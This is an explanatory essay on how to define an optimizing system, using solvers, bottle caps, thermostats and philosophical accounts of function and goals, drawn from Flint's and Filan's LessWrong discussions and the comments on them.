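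Engineers can often choose between direct solvers, which compute exact solutions, and iterative solvers, which produce a series of approximations, a distinction drawn in Communications of the ACM. For example, if **A** is a symmetric matrix and the function ½**x**ᵀ**Ax** − **b**ᵀ**x** is bowl-shaped, minimizing it amounts to solving **Ax** = **b**, which either kind can do. Lippert's lecture slides, *Non-linear optimization*, describe a direct method that factors **A** into **LL**ᵀ, where **L** has only zeros above its diagonal, then solves **Lz** = **b** and **L**ᵀ**x** = **z**. Lippert notes that direct methods usually take a lot of computation, which grows as the cube of the number of unknowns, so doubling the unknowns takes about eight times the work. An engineer might therefore use a direct method for a small problem and an iterative one for a large problem, and it would be odd if only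 the second program counted as optimizing.

Flint called the case fascinating but asked why requiring time was a problem for the definition. The discussion then turned to one-step methods that contain iteration. The quadratic formula, for example, includes a square root, which computers often calculate by repeated approximation. Hidden iteration is also a reason to be suspicious of the log-table routine, which takes only three steps because whoever compiled the tables had already done the approximating.

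The commenter replied that the iteration in such cases solves a subproblem, not the original problem. For example, the square-root step in the quadratic formula finds a number with a given square, whatever the user wanted to minimize. The commenter thought this difference might matter for AI, because if a system iterates on subproblems but combines the results in a single pass, aligning the iterative parts may not align the whole system.

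Another LessWrong user, newstorkcity, argued that the one-step solver passes Flint's test after all. The program writes its answer to an output register, a place in the computer's memory. The register could hold any number beforehand, so the basin is all its possible contents and the target is the correct answer. If the solver runs in a loop and keeps taking new functions, the basin also includes the contents of the input register. Under the definition, newstorkcity thought, the one-step program is if anything more of an optimizer than the iterative one, because it reaches the target sooner.

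This is a fair reading of the definition, but it also counts programs that solve nothing as optimizers. A 64-bit register has 2⁶⁴ possible contents. A program that always writes zero reduces them to one, a reduction of 64 bits, the same as for a program that writes the correct answer. Another commenter had raised a similar example, a program that repeatedly sets a variable to zero and seems more powerful if the variable is larger. So the one-step solver can pass, but only because it overwrites the register, regardless of how good its answer is.

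The two square-root routines do respond differently to errors partway through. If someone changes 0.15052 to 0.2 in the log-table routine, it returns 1.585. If someone changes the guess in Flint's loop, later steps correct it. But Flint's code stops once the slope is smaller than one hundred-millionth, and if someone overwrites the guess after that, the guess stays wrong.

One commenter suggested using *maximize* for finding the state with the highest value, with no reference to time, and *optimize* for starting from one state and finding a better one. On this usage, the one-step solver maximizes without optimizing. The commenter admitted that people often treat the words as synonyms, but separating them explains why a program can solve an "optimization problem" without being an optimizing system.

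The exclusion of one-step solvers matters less when a program acts on the world repeatedly. Under Flint's definition, a neural network that identifies faces in a single pass is not an optimizing system. But suppose a similar network steers a car, computing each turn in one pass from the latest camera image. Nothing in the network converges on an answer, yet the car returns to its lane when the wind pushes it aside. The system of network, car and road therefore passes the convergence test, although the network alone does not. Anyone using the test to judge whether a controller is dangerous would have to apply it to the controller and its surroundings together.

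### What a thing is for and what it pursues

A cap can be *for* holding water in without *pursuing* that goal. In *Functions* (1973), the philosopher Larry Wright separates the two ideas. Goal-directedness belongs to behavior, whereas chairs and windpipes have functions without behaving at all. A behavior's goal can also differ from its function. Some freshwater plankton move up and down during the day to keep the light around them roughly constant. Experiments with artificial lights can show that constant light is the goal, but the function of the behavior is to keep the plankton's oxygen supply constant, which works because oxygen normally varies with sunlight.

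Wright defined functions by how a thing came to be where it is. The function of X is Z if

1. X is there because it does Z, and
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

A cap is on a bottle because caps keep water in, and the water stays in because the cap is there. Keeping water in is therefore the cap's function. This definition of function doesn't require an object to respond to anything, so it also fits hammers and fuses. A boulder that happens to dam a stream has no function, but it would acquire one if a farmer decided to leave it there because it holds back water.

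An ordinary clock also has a function, but according to a summary on the website abstractmachine, it does not readjust itself toward the result it was designed for. If it is ten minutes slow, it stays slow. A radio-controlled clock has the same function but also behaves in a goal-directed way, because it corrects itself using a broadcast signal.

Andrew Woodfield, in a 1976 book also titled *Teleology*, set a stricter standard for goals. His central case was a person who acts because they want a result and believe the action will help. On his account, machines have goals only to the extent that something inside them resembles this desire and belief. A bottle cap has no such internal state, and whether a float valve does is debatable. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, describe the division between systems governed by causes and systems that direct themselves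 toward goals as a centuries-old philosophical puzzle.

In *Wright on Functions* (1976), Christopher Boorse found a problem with Wright's definition. A scientist notices a leak in a hose that carries chlorine gas, but the gas knocks the scientist out before anyone can repair the hose. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the release of gas is a consequence of the leak. Wright's definition therefore implies that the leak's function is to release gas, though the leak seems to have no function.

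Boorse proposed that a thing has a function when it contributes to the goal of some goal-directed system. The cap has a function because it helps a person who wants to keep their water, whereas the leak helps nobody achieve anything. But this definition depends on an account of goals, and Boorse took his from Sommerhoff, whose account is close to Flint's idea of convergence despite perturbations. Someone who follows Boorse therefore can't use the distinction between the cap and the leak as an independent check on Flint's test.

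Distinguishing functions from goals works well for the screw cap because that cap does so little, but it doesn't settle the case of the self-closing cap. The spring's function is to shut the lid, and the lid does close again whenever someone opens it. Whether the cap also *pursues* being closed depends on whether a spring's pull counts as goal-directed behavior, and philosophers had the same dispute about marbles and pendulums.

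### Things downstream from an optimizer

One commenter on Filan's post pointed out that optimizers had produced both the cap and the liver. The commenter proposed keeping the simple counterfactual definition but applying it to the term *downstream from an optimizer* of the objective instead of "optimizer". The cap would then be evidence of a designer who wanted to keep water in, but would not be an optimizer itself.

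Filan thought this was important but gave two examples where the proposal seems wrong. It implies that the Earth's crust is downstream from something that optimizes the number of Holiday Inns, because there would be no Holiday Inns without the crust. It also implies that Filan's liver is downstream from an optimizer of his income.

The commenter replied that the thing must also be *causally* downstream of the optimizer. This rules out the crust, which formed long before anyone wanted to build hotels. It also rules out the liver, unless something that helped produce it was optimizing for Filan's income, and evolution was not.

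Causation alone is still too weak a requirement. Suppose a designer who wants to keep water in bottles accidentally scratches a mold, and the scratch leaves a ridge on the caps that improves the seal. The designer caused the ridge, and it serves the designer's objective, but nobody chose it. If the designer later notices the ridge and keeps it because it improves the seal, the ridge becomes part of the design.

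With Wright's first condition added, a thing would be downstream from an optimizer of some objective only if the optimizer made or kept it *because* it serves that objective. This excludes the unnoticed ridge and includes the one the designer decided to keep. It also excludes the leak in Boorse's example, because no optimizer made or kept the leak to release gas.

Filan suggested a different repair, using "natural subgoals". Sealing the neck is a natural subgoal of keeping water in a bottle, but forming a planetary crust is not one of building hotels. He found this hopeful because a subgoal is a computational notion, so it might lead to the kind of definition he wanted, based on how a system works internally. A designer may well have had "seal the neck" as a step in a plan, but the idea is harder to apply to livers because evolution doesn't make plans.

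Even with these repairs, the proposal only identifies optimized artifacts. Training optimizes reward, so every controller it produces is downstream from an optimizer, whether the controller consists of fixed responses or pursues a metric of its own. Saying that bottle caps are *merely* downstream from an optimizer requires another test to show that they are not optimizers too.

### Judging the person and the tool together

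Flint would treat a tool as he treated the liver, and ask only whether the whole system it belongs to is an optimizing system. He describes a building crew in a sealed chamber with food, lighting, materials and a blueprint. If someone removes some walls at night, the crew replaces them the next day. The chamber tends to end up containing a finished house, so it is an optimizing system. A hammer in the chamber contributes to this, but in Flint's view the question of whether the hammer is an optimizer need not have an answer.

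Treating a tool, its users and the world together as the optimizing system avoids misclassifying the hammer. It also fits the way people use tools, since a hammer drives no nails while it sits in a drawer and can help either build a house or demolish one. The disadvantage is that people often have to make decisions about one part of the system. Filan wanted to know whether to deploy a particular controller, and learning that the controller, its users and the world together form an optimizing system doesn't help much with that decision.

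A commenter on Flint's essay considered identifying the part of a system that does the optimizing by checking which changes the system recovers from. The system should recover from changes to the object it works on but break down after changes to the engine that does the optimizing. A room with a thermostat recovers when someone opens a window, but not when someone cuts the thermostat's wires. The commenter concluded that this was only a useful heuristic, because a well-built AI should keep working when a server fails or some of its data is corrupted. Flint agreed.

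The heuristic also misclassifies a bottle cap. Shaking a capped bottle spills no water, but a hole in the cap lets the water escape. Because the system tolerates changes to the water but not to the cap, the cap counts as the engine under the heuristic.

### Whether the cap solves a task

The commenter who extended Flint's definition to individual objects counted an object as *solving* a task if adding it to the environment creates an optimizing system for the task's target. The commenter also proposed comparing such objects by their *performance* and the *generality* of their intelligence. Performance depends on how quickly the system reaches the target and how well it withstands perturbations. Generality depends on how many different tasks the object can solve and how well it performs on them.

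Under this definition, a cap alone does not solve the task of keeping a bottle full, because an empty bottle stays empty with a cap on. But suppose a person puts one missing parcel back into the ten-parcel bottle every ten hours, and the bottle counts as full if it holds at least eight parcels.

- *Without the cap*, each parcel has only a 35% chance of lasting from one visit to the next. The bottle averages about 1.5 parcels just after a visit, whether it started full or empty.
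- *With the cap*, which the person opens only for a moment, each parcel has a 99% chance of lasting until the next visit. An empty bottle reaches eight parcels in three or four days, then almost always has at least that many. If someone takes a few out, the person gradually replaces them.

When the person is already part of the environment, adding the cap makes the environment converge on a full bottle, which it otherwise wouldn't do. Under the definition, the cap therefore gets full credit for solving the task. If the environment is instead a capped bottle with nobody around, adding the person has the same effect, so the person also gets full credit.

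The same cap loses this credit if the hourly helper from earlier replaces the slow person. That helper keeps at least eight parcels in the bottle about 93% of the time even without a cap, so the bottle is already an optimizing system and adding a cap does not turn it into one. The cap raises the long-run chance of having all ten parcels inside from 35% to 99%, but this doesn't count as good performance, because the commenter defined performance only for objects that solve the task. The cap's credit therefore depends on who else is present, as did the score of the Go player with a stronger player waiting.

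The commenter noticed a related problem with software. An accounting program and its user together form an optimizing system for correct accounts, and a video game and its player form one for winning the game. The commenter thought the definition should not count such programs as optimizing AI, and suggested requiring the system to withstand any perturbation in what people do. This requirement would also exclude the cap, because the bottle would slowly empty if the person stopped refilling it.

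The requirement is too strict because few machines would withstand *any* human behavior, since a person can usually unplug or smash them. The requirement is also too narrow. If a machine refills the bottle every ten hours, the system doesn't depend on anybody's behavior in the same way, so the cap solves the task again until somebody interferes with the machine.

Dividing the credit between the cap and the person would not distinguish them. Economists sometimes divide credit using the Shapley value, which averages what each participant adds over every order in which they could have joined. If the bottle starts empty, the cap alone achieves nothing and the slow person alone achieves almost nothing, but together they keep the bottle full. Each gets about half the credit, even though only the person notices that parcels are missing and puts them back.

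Flint liked the commenter's idea of generality and added that the object should solve its task in a reasonably broad range of environments. He also pointed out that the object would need some information about which target to reach. A robot could put a vase in many different places if someone entered new coordinates, although this amounts to using a slightly different robot each time. A cap has no such setting and helps only where something else supplies the water. The person could fill the bottle, empty it or pour the water into a kettle, and so is much more general. But a thermostat without a dial also does only one job, and only where it has a heater to switch, so generality does little to distinguish it from a cap.
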